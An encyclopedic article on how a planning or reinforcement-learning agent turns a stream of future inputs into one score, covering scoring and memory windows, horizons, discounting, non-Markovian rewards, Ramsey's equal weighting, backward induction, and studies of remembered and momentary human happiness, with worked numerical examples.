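# How an agent should score its future: which inputs count as current, how far ahead to look, and how to weight later rewards

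## The choices in scoring a stream of future inputs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A planning agent predicts what it would probably observe after each available action, then takes the action with the best prospects. To compare prospects, it needs a number for each possible future. But a future is a stream of moments, some of which may go well and others badly, so the agent's designer has to choose how to turn the stream into one number. This means deciding how recent an observation must be to count towards a given moment's score, how many future moments to include in the total, and whether distant moments should weigh as much as near ones. Decision theorists, economists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback) have given conflicting answers.

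### The agent and its inputs

Models of such agents usually divide time into steps. At each step the agent receives an input, meaning everything it observes at that step, and responds with an action. The next input depends in part on that action. This setup assumes very little. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, that the steps need not be equal lengths of time, and that an action can be a voltage sent to a motor or a decision about going to graduate school.

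Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose inputs are data from cameras and other sensors, and whose actions are motor movements and packets sent over a network. Agents built on language models work in the same loop. In the example text game in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent types "go south" and its next input is "You are in front of a garden". *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's input is the current web page and the shopping instruction, its action is a search or a click, and its next input is the page that follows.

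An agent's history is the full sequence of its inputs and actions up to a given step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history, including those that never occur. Because the agent cannot be sure how the world will respond, one policy can lead to many futures. The agent judges the policy by its expected value, which it calculates by multiplying each future's score by its probability and adding the results. If a policy leads to a future scored 4 with probability 3/4 and a future scored 8 with probability 1/4, its expected value is 3 + 2 = 5.

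A single future is usually given a number in two stages. Each moment gets a score for how desirable it is, and the return is the weighted sum of these scores along the future. Sometimes the score arrives as part of the latest input, in which case it is called the reward. In Leike's example, the reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. A designer can also have the agent compute scores itself from what it has observed. Sutton and Barto at first define the return only as "some specific function of the reward sequence", and ask which aspect of the sequence the agent should maximise. Most of the disagreement is over which function to use.

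### A general rule for the value of a history

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, state a rule wide enough to hold most of the proposals, and use it to define four agents with very different aims. They based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. In slightly adapted notation it has two lines:

V(t, h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + the largest V(t, ha) over all actions a

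V(t, ha) = the sum, over all inputs o, of ρ(o | ha) × V(t, hao)

Here t is the step at which the agent decides, h is a possible history, and k is the step at which h ends. We write ha for h followed by the action a, and hao for ha followed by the next input o.

The term u(h) is the score of the moment at which h ends. Ring and Orseau keep it between 0 and 1, mostly for convenience, since dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison. The weight w(t, k) is how much the score at step k counts in a decision made at step t. On the second line, ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to input o after history h and action a, so this line is an expectation over the possible next inputs. The "largest" on the first line reflects the assumption that at each later point the agent will take the action that looks best from there. The agent applies the two lines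 in turn, out to the last step that has any weight, and then takes the action with the highest V(t, ha).

In this calculation, k ranges over future steps while t stays fixed at the moment of decision. The agent therefore plans as if its later choices will follow today's weights. At each later step it recalculates with a new t, and if the new weights are inconsistent with the old ones, it may abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

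Sutton and Barto's chapter illustrates the rule with a recycling robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low, and on a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can scores 1. Searching on a low battery may drain the battery completely, which scores −3, and the robot is then rescued and its battery restored to high. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as variables, so we assume that a completed search yields 2 cans, waiting yields half a can on average, and a search on a low battery drains it completely half the time.

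If only one step has weight, searching on a low battery is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, recharging is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the robot waits. If the following step has the same weight, it adds 2 when the battery is then high, because the robot will search, and 0.5 when it is low, because the robot will wait. Waiting now is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, searching is worth ½ × (2 + 0.5) + ½ × (−3 + 2) = 0.75 and recharging is worth 0 + 2 = 2, so the robot recharges. Only w differs between the two cases; the robot's beliefs and scores are the same.

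The designer makes these choices in separate parts of the rule. The function u sets the scoring window, the stretch of past inputs on which a moment's score depends. Depending on u, a delivery robot can score only in the step when it hands over the parcel, or also at every later step because the handover is in its history. The function w sets the horizon, which is the last future step with any weight, and any discounting. Bill Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* uses the same recursion but replaces w with a constant discount factor, a fixed number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a score once for each step of delay.

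The recursion can be unrolled into a single expected sum. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes this as the expectation of w(t, k) × u(history up to step k), added up over every k from t onwards. An agent that maximises reward is the special case in which u is the reward in the latest input. Real agents only approximate this sum, because the number of branches grows too quickly to calculate it in full. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible inputs at each step, looking just five steps ahead already produces 10 billion branches.

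The rule also assumes that the value of a future is the sum of the values of its moments. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) instead assign a single utility to the whole history, which merges u and w into one function. Their version is more general, but the two-part rule makes the choices discussed here explicit.

### The scoring window and the memory window

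The scoring window is different from the memory window, which is the stretch of past inputs the agent can use to predict and choose. For example, if a robot's score depends only on its present battery level, its scoring window is a single input. But to predict the level ten minutes from now, the robot may need an hour of past readings, because they show how fast the battery drains on a slope or under a heavy load. Limiting the robot's memory to the latest reading would make it worse at reaching its goal without changing the goal. Extending the scoring window to an hour would change the goal, because one dip in the battery could then lower the score of every moment for the next hour.

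*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives exact counterparts of both ideas. It lists rewards separately from observations, and defines the reward memory length of a task as the smallest n for which the last n observations give the same expected reward as the full history. The transition memory length is the corresponding number for predicting the next observation. The policy memory length is how far back the agent's choice of action depends on its observations. The paper proves that an agent can act optimally with no more memory than the larger of the reward length and the transition length. For the battery robot, the reward length is one reading and the transition length is an hour of readings, so an hour of memory is enough.

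In other tasks, an agent may need to remember far less than the scoring window covers. Episodic MuJoCo is a set of simulated-robot tasks, up to 1,000 steps long, that give the total reward for all the steps only at the last one. The reward therefore depends on the whole episode, yet Ni and colleagues estimate that the best policy needs only the latest observation. The robot can't change what earlier steps earned, and its current position and speed are enough to choose the next movement. If the speed is hidden, as in some other simulated tasks, the robot needs two successive positions to work it out. A designer can therefore infer rather little about how much the agent must remember from the length of the scoring window.

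The distinction can be easy to miss in textbook examples. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot can decide from its current charge alone because they assume that the state, as defined, already includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

### Three streams of scores

Changing the weights can reverse a decision even when the forecasts and scores stay the same. Suppose an agent at step 0 can choose between three courses of action, each with a guaranteed outcome. Stream A scores 5 at step 0 and 0 after that. Stream B scores 8 at step 3 and 0 at every other step. Stream C scores 1 at every step. Let every step up to the horizon have weight 1 and every later step weight 0. The returns are then as follows.

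| Steps counted | Stream A | Stream B | Stream C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 (steps 0 to 2) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| First 5 (steps 0 to 4) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| First 10 (steps 0 to 9) | 5 | 8 | 10 |

An agent that counts three steps picks A, one that counts five picks B, and one that counts ten picks C. B overtakes A at four steps, when the horizon first includes step 3. C ties with B at eight steps and leads from nine onwards, by a margin that grows without limit. Someone who finds one of these choices obviously right probably has a particular job in mind: a quick gain, a project that yields a single reward, or a service that has to keep running.

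A designer cannot avoid these choices by counting every future step equally with no horizon. Both C and a stream that scores 1 only at every hundredth step then have infinite totals, so the two streams can't be compared by their totals. Leike gives this tendency of infinite sums to diverge as the reason for favoring the present over the future. Wyeth and Hutter describe another failure, in which an agent has one action that earns a reward only the first time the agent takes it. Taking it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. With no discounting and no last step, waiting one step longer always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so every policy has a better one and none is best.

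In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his AIXI model, and he repeated this judgement in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. When he proposed AIXI, he did not know whether the choice would matter little, as long as the horizon was long enough, or be a central topic for any general planning agent.

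The main views differ on three questions. The first is whether a discount factor is part of what the designer wants or a setting that helps the agent learn or plan. The second is whether an agent that favours early success ends up with less success overall. The third is whether the designer's goal, once carefully stated, already determines the scoring window and the weights or leaves some of them open.

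## Scoring the latest input, a recent window, or the whole history

In standard reinforcement learning, a moment's score is the reward in the latest input alone. A designer could instead score a moment by the last n inputs, or by everything since the agent started. These rules suit different goals, though in one important case it makes no difference whether the agent scores the latest input or an average of recent ones.

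### What each rule is good for

The main reason to score only the latest input is to count each reward once. If a delivery is worth 1, the agent should get 1 for it at the step when it happens. An agent that still scores for a parcel it delivered an hour ago is getting credit for something it can no longer affect. A score based only on the latest input can still reflect the past, because the designer decides what goes into an input. For example, the input could include a battery gauge and a count of today's deliveries, which both summarise earlier events.

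Some goals, though, concern a stretch of time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that should ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Taking a pill at 4 p.m. is good if the last one was at 8 a.m. and bad if it was at 3 p.m., even though the moment itself looks the same in both cases. People also propose windows because instruments are noisy and an average of ten readings is more reliable than one. This reason is weaker, because it supports using old readings to estimate the present, which is the job of the memory window. The score can still depend only on the present.

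Other goals can only be scored from the whole history. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward given only the first time a goal is achieved, so the score depends on whether the goal was achieved before, however long ago. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear power plant, where operators must carry out a series of operations in a set order. In a conversation, a reply of "yes" may be helpful or disastrous depending on a question asked much earlier. Scoring whole histories is also the most general rule, since a score that ignores all but the latest input is still a function of the history, and some theorists argue that any preference can be written as a score over histories. But no two moments of an agent's life have the same full history, so the agent can't apply what it learned at one moment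 to later ones unless it has some way to group histories.

### When a window changes nothing

Let r(k) be the score of the input at step k taken by itself. Suppose a designer replaces it with the plain average of the last n such scores:

u(k) = [r(k) + r(k−1) + … + r(k−n+1)] / n

Suppose also that the future has no last step and that an agent deciding at step t multiplies the score at step k by γ^(k−t), where γ is a constant discount factor.

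Now take one future input, at step j. It enters n successive averages, those for steps j, j+1 and so on up to j+n−1, and makes up 1/n of each. The first of these averages has weight γ^(j−t), the next has γ times that, and the last has γ^(n−1) times that. Altogether the input's weight is

γ^(j−t) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) / n

Under latest-input scoring its weight would have been γ^(j−t). The extra factor doesn't contain j, so it is the same for every future input and comes out of the sum:

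window return = (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1))/n × latest-input return + K

The constant K comes from inputs that arrived before step t but still fall inside the first few windows. An input from m steps before t, with m less than n, contributes r(t−m) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1−m))/n. These inputs are already fixed when the agent decides, so K is the same for every plan.

With n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the factor is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.903. Two plans with latest-input returns of 10 and 9 have window returns of 9.03 and 8.13, each plus K, so the agent prefers the first plan under either score. Its preference is also the same under uncertainty, because multiplying every possible return by the same positive number and adding a constant does the same to the expected values. The inputs in the window can also have unequal weights. If the designer gives the input from i steps ago a weight c(i), with no weight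 negative and at least one positive, the factor becomes the sum of c(i) × γ^i.

For an agent that plans perfectly, it makes no difference whether the score averages the last three inputs or the last three hundred. An agent that learns by trial and error could well find the longer window harder, because the credit for one good action is then spread over three hundred steps and mixed with the credit for its other actions.

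Averaging over n inputs gives each input the average of the weights at its own step and the n−1 steps after it. This leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged when discounting is constant and the future is endless. Trouble is more likely with other discounting or a finite future, because averaging can then change those proportions.

### What breaks the equivalence

When each step's score is the average value of the last n inputs, a fixed end gives the final inputs less weight than earlier ones. Suppose every step up to a last step T has weight 1 and later steps have weight 0. The input at step T enters only one average, so it counts for 1/n of its value. The input before it enters two and counts for 2/n, and only inputs at least n−1 steps before T count in full.

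This can reverse a decision, as the three streams from the previous section show over steps 0 to 4. Stream A scores 5 at step 0, stream B scores 8 at step 3, and stream C scores 1 at every step. If only the latest input counts at each step, B wins with 8 against 5 for each of the others. If each step's score is instead the average of the last four inputs, with zeros before step 0, A wins. The 5 in stream A enters four averages and counts in full, while the 8 in stream B enters only the averages for steps 3 and 4 and counts for half. The returns become 5 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for C. The designer may have wanted only to smooth the scores, but the agent now favours early success. Scoring for n−1 more steps after the last input that matters, with zeros for the new inputs, corrects this.

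Even without a fixed end, the equivalence fails if the score has a threshold. Suppose a robot scores 1 at each step if it has charged its battery within the last n steps, counting the present one, and 0 otherwise. With n = 1, it must charge at every step to earn the full score. With n = 3, it can earn the full score by charging every third step, which leaves two steps out of three free for other work. If each delivery made in a free step adds 0.6, the robot with n = 1 does best to charge at every step, since charging earns 1 and a delivery earns 0.6. The robot with n = 3 earns 4.2 in every three steps by charging once and delivering twice, while constant charging would earn it 3.

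A comparison over six steps shows that the threshold is responsible, not the window. One plan charges only at steps 0, 1 and 2, and another only at steps 0 and 3.

| Score of a moment | Charges at 0, 1 and 2 | Charges at 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the robot charged at this step | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the last three steps spent charging | 3 | 2 |
| 1 if it charged in any of the last three steps | 5 | 6 |

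A charge adds the same amount to the average whatever else is in the window. With the threshold, a second charge in the same window adds nothing, so the value of charging now depends on when the robot last charged. The pill example also works this way, except that a second pill does harm.

Scoring only the latest input can still work for the charging robot. The designer cares about recent charging only because it keeps the robot from running flat, and could instead score the battery gauge, which is in the latest input. This works whenever a current measurement captures what the designer cares about. It works less well for the pills, unless the robot can measure the drug in the patient's blood.

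### Putting the past into the state

Most methods for computing or learning a good policy assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that the current state and the agent's action alone determine the reward. The value of a state is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation. The equation fails for non-Markovian rewards, which depend on the history, because the same state can have a different value depending on what came before it.

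The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. For the charging robot with n = 3, the state only needs to include whether the robot last charged at the latest step, one step before that, or earlier. This record and the robot's next action determine the next score, so the standard methods work again, though there may be up to three times as many states.

Thiébaux and colleagues define when such an enlarged problem is equivalent to the original. Its states must offer the same actions with the same probable effects, and the rewards must match along every possible sequence of states. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is then also optimal for the original. In their smallest example, the environment has two states and the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second. Adding one bit to record whether the agent has been there before turns the two states into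 four, only one of which carries a reward.

The number of extra states can grow quickly. If there are ten possible inputs and the score depends arbitrarily on the last five, the record needs 100,000 possible values. Many solution methods slow down as states multiply, and Thiébaux and colleagues warn that designing a compact record by hand can be very difficult. Their software starts from a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "p has been true at some point", and works out the necessary record automatically. It builds only the parts of the enlarged problem that the planner reaches.

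Rens and colleagues treat the case in which the agent doesn't know the reward rule. They represent the rule as a small machine with a finite number of nodes, which moves between nodes as events occur and gives a reward at each move. In their example, an agent that finds a treasure map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to a jeweller receives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. If it goes from the map to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it receives 10 and then nothing. The agent learns the machine by trying chosen sequences of events and recording the rewards. Pairing the machine's current node with the environment's current state makes every reward immediate again.

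Some rewards depend on more history than a small record can hold. In *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023) study rewards that shrink each time the agent collects them, as a second ice cream is less enjoyable than the first. A state that gives reward r on the first visit gives λr on the second and λ²r on the third, with λ between 0 and 1. A complete record would need a count of past visits to every state. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that no Bellman equation exists for these rewards in terms of value and immediate reward alone. They obtained one by having the agent also learn how much it should expect to visit each state, with repeat visits counting for less. They tested agents in four simulated rooms where rewards halved at each visit. Agents that assumed rewards shrank too slowly stayed too long at a reward, and those that assumed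 rewards shrank too fast left too early.

When a chatbot's reward depends on the whole conversation, it may be impossible for people to specify what the chatbot should record. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn what to record. The agent updates an internal summary after every input and chooses its actions based on the summary alone. Training adjusts the update rule and the choice of action together to increase reward. In five test environments, this did better than methods that train the summary to predict future observations, probably because much of what helps with prediction is irrelevant to reward.

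### Learning which inputs to keep

An agent can also save memory by choosing which old inputs to keep. The common practice is frame stacking, in which the agent keeps its k most recent observations and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) proposes adaptive stacking, in which the agent chooses at each step both how to act and which stored observation to discard, and learns both choices from the same reward.

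Their main test is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or red signal at the start, walks down a plain grey corridor, and at the junction must take the turn that matches the signal. They trained agents for a million steps on a corridor of length 16. Frame stacking had to store 16 observations to keep the signal in memory until the junction, while adaptive stacking had to store only two. They then tested the trained agents on a corridor of length one million. The adaptive agents took the correct turn every time, with each of the neural network designs tried, and the frame-stacking agents failed. The smaller memory needed in training is the more informative result, because a stack of 16 can't reach back a million steps. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target that moved every 50 steps and was visible only for the first two steps after each move. Adaptive stacking with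 four observations did better on this task than frame stacking with 50.

This work concerns memory, not scoring. The reward for a given turn is the same whichever observations the agent has kept. The agent may misjudge its return and still act well. In a short corridor, an agent that remembers only the signal and the latest grey square can't tell whether the reward is one, two or three steps away. With γ = 0.9, it estimates its return as the average of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, or about 0.81. The true value at the start is 0.729, but the agent still turns the right way.

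A scoring rule can be just as selective about the past, as in the example of the single bit for a first achievement. But the method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues can't choose that bit for the designer, because it needs a scoring rule to determine which observations help earn reward and therefore matter.

### Adding up moments of experience

Economists and psychologists have argued over the same choice for human lives. The basic quantity in *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) is instant utility, how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at one moment. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an episode. Remembered utility is how the person rates the episode afterwards.

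Kahneman and colleagues derive a rule for total utility from three axioms. Adding a neutral period doesn't change the total. Making any moment better never lowers it. Replacing part of an experience with one that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility is the sum over time of some increasing function of instant utility, with neutral moments counted as zero. Total utility therefore doesn't depend on the order of the moments or how long ago they happened.

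The axiom about replacing parts is the most important one, and it applies to instant utilities rather than activities. Kahneman and colleagues accept that it fails for activities, because whether a hard walk in the afternoon beats reading a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. But someone who played tennis all morning will enjoy the walk less, and the instant utility already includes that lower enjoyment. This is the best argument for scoring the latest input, since it lets the past matter to any degree as long as the present reading reflects its effects.

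*Back to Kahneman* (2024) expresses doubt that such readings exist outside the laboratory. It argues that we can add episodes up only if our measurements capture everything relevant about each moment and each episode doesn't depend on the others we combine it with. Stretches of life that meet both conditions may be hard to find.

People's ratings of past episodes don't follow the adding rule. Kahneman and colleagues review experiments in which the average of the most intense moment and the final one predicted remembered utility well, and duration hardly mattered. In one, participants watched 16 short films, some pleasant and some gruesome, in versions of about 45 or 120 seconds, and moved a slider to report how they felt. The average of peak and end correlated with their later ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the correlations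 with duration were 0.06 and −0.02. Patients who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy showed the same pattern. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied a good deal in length, but duration correlated with the patients' overall rating at only 0.03.

Adding discomfort to the end of an unpleasant experience can make people judge it less bad. In one experiment, 32 people did two trials. In the short trial, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 people whose pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The average pain among those 21 was 8.5 out of 14 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at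 the end. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half, who rated the whole procedure as less bad.

An agent could easily maximise remembered utility. The score would depend on the whole episode, but the agent would need to store only the most intense moment so far. However, it would prolong a painful procedure if that improved the ending. Most people seem to reject this rule when they see it plainly. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always choose the one with less pain. This suggests that duration neglect is a mistake in evaluation rather than a considered view about what matters. A designer who trains an agent on people's ratings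 of finished episodes should expect the agent to neglect duration too.

There is some evidence of the same neglect in daily life. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), in *The duration of daily activities has no impact on measures of overall wellbeing*, found that people who spent longer in happier activities did not report being happier overall. They take this as a challenge to current measures of happiness. It could also mean that an extra hour of a pleasant activity matters less than the adding rule implies. The finding is consistent with both explanations.

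### Happiness as a fading sum

Even a reading of someone's present happiness turns out to contain a record of the recent past. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three trials the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge and colleagues fitted this formula to each person's ratings:

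happiness after trial t = w0 + the sum, over all trials j up to t, of f^(t−j) × [w1 × CR(j) + w2 × EV(j) + w3 × RPE(j)]

CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person took that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error, meaning how far the outcome was above or below that average. The forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the effects fade. (Rutledge and colleagues write it as γ, but it runs backwards over past events and has nothing to do with discounting the future.)

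The average forgetting factor was 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across people, and the model explained 47% of the variation in happiness ratings. At 0.61, a pound won five trials ago has 8% of the effect of a pound just won. Prediction errors affected happiness more than expected payoffs did, so happiness depended largely on whether things were going better than expected. Participants earned £28.51 on average, yet were no happier at the end than at the start. The same pattern of weights appeared in a phone game with 18,420 players.

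If this model is right, then adding up happiness over time, as Kahneman and colleagues recommend, counts each event repeatedly. A win adds its full effect at first, then 0.61 of it, then 0.61², and so on, for a total of about 2.6 times the initial effect. Over an endless future, this doesn't change which plan is best, because the multiplier is the same for every event. The moving average gave the same result, with equal weights instead of fading ones. In a session with a fixed end, the multiplier is smaller for the last few events.

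Including prediction errors in the score can change which option an agent chooses. If a player knows the odds, the errors average out to zero, so a gamble raises predicted happiness on average only through its expected payoff. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people and found average weights of 0.14 per euro for certain amounts and 0.06 per euro for expected payoffs, on a happiness scale from 0 to 1. With these weights, a sure €0.50 adds 0.07 and a gamble worth €1 on average adds 0.06. An agent built to maximise this score would therefore choose the sure €0.50, even though the gamble pays twice as much on average.

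Vanhasbroeck and colleagues confirmed most of the original findings, and the model explained 54% of the variation. But it was no longer clearly better than the alternative models, and it was the best model for only about a quarter of the participants. The forgetting factor was also higher, at 0.81. They suggest this was because participants were shown their running total through most of the game, which would have kept earlier results in view. Other experiments with versions of the model have produced different averages. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* reports 0.67 for a game with a social element, and *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, which used a simpler formula containing only past rewards, reports 0.40.

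| Experiment | Average forgetting factor | Effect left after five trials |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* | 0.40 | 1% |
| Rutledge and colleagues | 0.61 | 8% |
| *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* | 0.67 | 14% |
| Vanhasbroeck and colleagues | 0.81 | 35% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't contradict one another, but a designer can't get from them a single length for the window over which events affect human happiness. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found no change in the forgetting factor between a stable game and a volatile one, although people might be expected to forget faster when their surroundings change quickly. They also found that happiness followed surprises about how likely a reward was, not surprises about its size.

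A more basic objection is that early events may weigh more than recent ones, the reverse of fading. In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, Keren, Zheng, Rutledge and colleagues (2021) proposed that people expect the average of all their outcomes so far, and that mood depends on the accumulated expectations. Early outcomes weigh more because they enter more of these averages. Keren and colleagues tested how well each model predicted a person's next mood rating from the earlier ones. Their model had a lower typical error in all five comparisons. The margin was small when wins and losses came at random (0.0165 against 0.0171) and larger among depressed adolescents (0.0043 against 0.0072). If they are right, the multiplier is not the same for every event, and the timing of a win affects how much it adds to the total.

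The fading sum is still widely used. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 volunteers twice, two weeks apart, with a lottery, a quiz and a set of puzzles, and found that fading sums of past feedback described mood accurately in all three. They single out a person's baseline mood and the weight of accumulated feedback as satisfactorily stable between sessions. The forgetting factor is harder to estimate. In simulations with realistic noise in the ratings, the correlation between the true and estimated factors ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, depending on the version of the model.

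## Counting every moment equally up to a fixed end

The simplest way to weight future scores is to give them all the same weight. The agent adds up its scores from the present step t to a last step m and ignores everything later:

return at step t = u(t) + u(t+1) + … + u(m)

In the general rule, the weight w(t, k) is then 1 for every step k from t to m and 0 after that. The view combines the claim that a moment's date is no reason to count it less with the claim that the agent's life or task provides a natural place to stop adding. Philosophers have mostly defended the equal weights, while engineers have mostly defended the fixed end.

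### Why the date might not matter

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it comes). The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick kept intensity and duration but dropped propinquity. As *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* recounts, he thought it self-evident that a "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reason to care more about one moment's experience than another's. He allowed that nearness matters in one way, by making an experience more certain.

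A planning agent can account for that exception without special weights, because it already weights each possible future by its probability. If the designer also lowers the weight of distant steps because they are uncertain, the agent counts that uncertainty twice.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, gave present and future enjoyment equal weight when working out how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He distinguished this from discounting money. Someone who can lend at an interest rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, but that doesn't settle whether next year's enjoyment matters less than this year's.

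Ramsey's nation lasts for ever, so its total enjoyment can be infinite. He avoided this problem by assuming that enjoyment has a highest obtainable level, which he called bliss, and adding up how far each year falls short of it. If bliss is 8, a nation that enjoys 3, 5, 7 and then 8 for ever has a total shortfall of 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. A nation that enjoys 4, 4, 6 and then 8 for ever does worse, with a shortfall of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The method also ranks some streams of scores whose totals are both infinite. If the highest possible score is 1, a stream that scores 1 at every step has a shortfall of 0, and one that scores 1 only at every hundredth step has an infinite shortfall. But the method can't rank the hundredth-step stream against one that scores 1 only at every other step, because both shortfalls are infinite.

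The resulting rule for saving has a short derivation, which Ramsey credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year. If it spends one more pound, it gains the marginal utility of a pound, meaning the enjoyment that one extra pound brings. It also arrives at every later stage on the way to bliss 1/z of a year late, so it swaps 1/z of a year of bliss for 1/z of a year at its present level. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals this loss:

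yearly savings × marginal utility of a pound = bliss − present enjoyment

In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Living on the remaining £200 gives an enjoyment of 3, bliss is 8, and an extra pound of spending adds about 1/60. The amount saved times the enjoyment from an extra pound (300/60) then equals the gap between bliss and current enjoyment (8 − 3), since both are 5. Ramsey conceded that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. A critic could take the figure as evidence against equal weights, though it may be high partly because of Ramsey's other assumptions, such as that no war or earthquake will destroy the savings.

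Ramsey himself had also taken a different view in an earlier talk to a private Cambridge society, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. He said that he applied perspective to time as well as space, and that the cooling of the world was so far off that its present value was "almost nothing". It is unclear from the notes whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was just more careful in print. Sidgwick and Ramsey both assert the equality of moments more than they argue for it. Their case is strongest as a challenge to explain why anyone should still discount later moments once the calculation accounts separately for probability and interest.

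### Tasks that end by themselves

An engineer can weight all rewards equally without taking an ethical position. In chess, a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 30, and the game ends on its own. Developers often don't discount later rewards for the same reason when they train language models on tasks that end.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that plays one chess game after another and receives a reward of 1 for each win. If it maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, because almost every move brings no reward. If it maximised the sum of all its future rewards, it would try to win as many games as it could. It would play just as well with a limited horizon much longer than a typical game.

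If the agent's work divides into independent episodes, each starting at a set step whatever the agent does, extending the horizon past the end of the current episode doesn't change the agent's choices. A move in the current episode can't affect the scores in later ones, so those scores add the same amount to the total for every available move. For example, if no episode lasts longer than 60 steps, horizons of 60, 1,000 and a million steps all lead to the same choices.

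The set starting steps matter because equal weights would favour speed if each game began as soon as the last one ended. With 600 moves left, an agent that wins in 30 moves could then win 20 games, while one that needs 60 could win only 10.

### Working backwards from the last step

With a fixed end, the agent can calculate its best policy by working backward from the last step, m, to the present. Nothing after step m counts, so the value at step m + 1 is 0. For step m, the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. For step m − 1, it picks the action with the highest sum of expected score at that step and expected value at step m, which it has already calculated. It does the same for each earlier step.

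Suppose an agent has one item to sell. At each step a buyer offers a whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely, and the agent can't go back to an offer it has refused. At the last step the agent should accept any offer, which brings in 3.5 on average. One step earlier, it should accept only an offer above 3.5. Half the time it accepts 4, 5 or 6, which average 5, and otherwise it waits for the last offer. Its expected score with two offers left is therefore ½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25. With three offers left, the agent should refuse a 4, because waiting brings in 4.25 on average.

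| Offers left, including this one | Offers to accept | Expected score before seeing the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 3.50 |
| 2 | 4 or more | 4.25 |
| 3 | 5 or more | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5 or more | 4.94 |
| 5 | 5 or more | 5.13 |
| 6 | only 6 | 5.27 |

The agent should accept a 5 when five offers are left but refuse it when six are left. Its state therefore needs to include the number of steps remaining, much as the charging robot's state needed a record of its last charge. If the agent can't tell how much time is left, it has to use the same rule throughout, and no single rule is best at every step.

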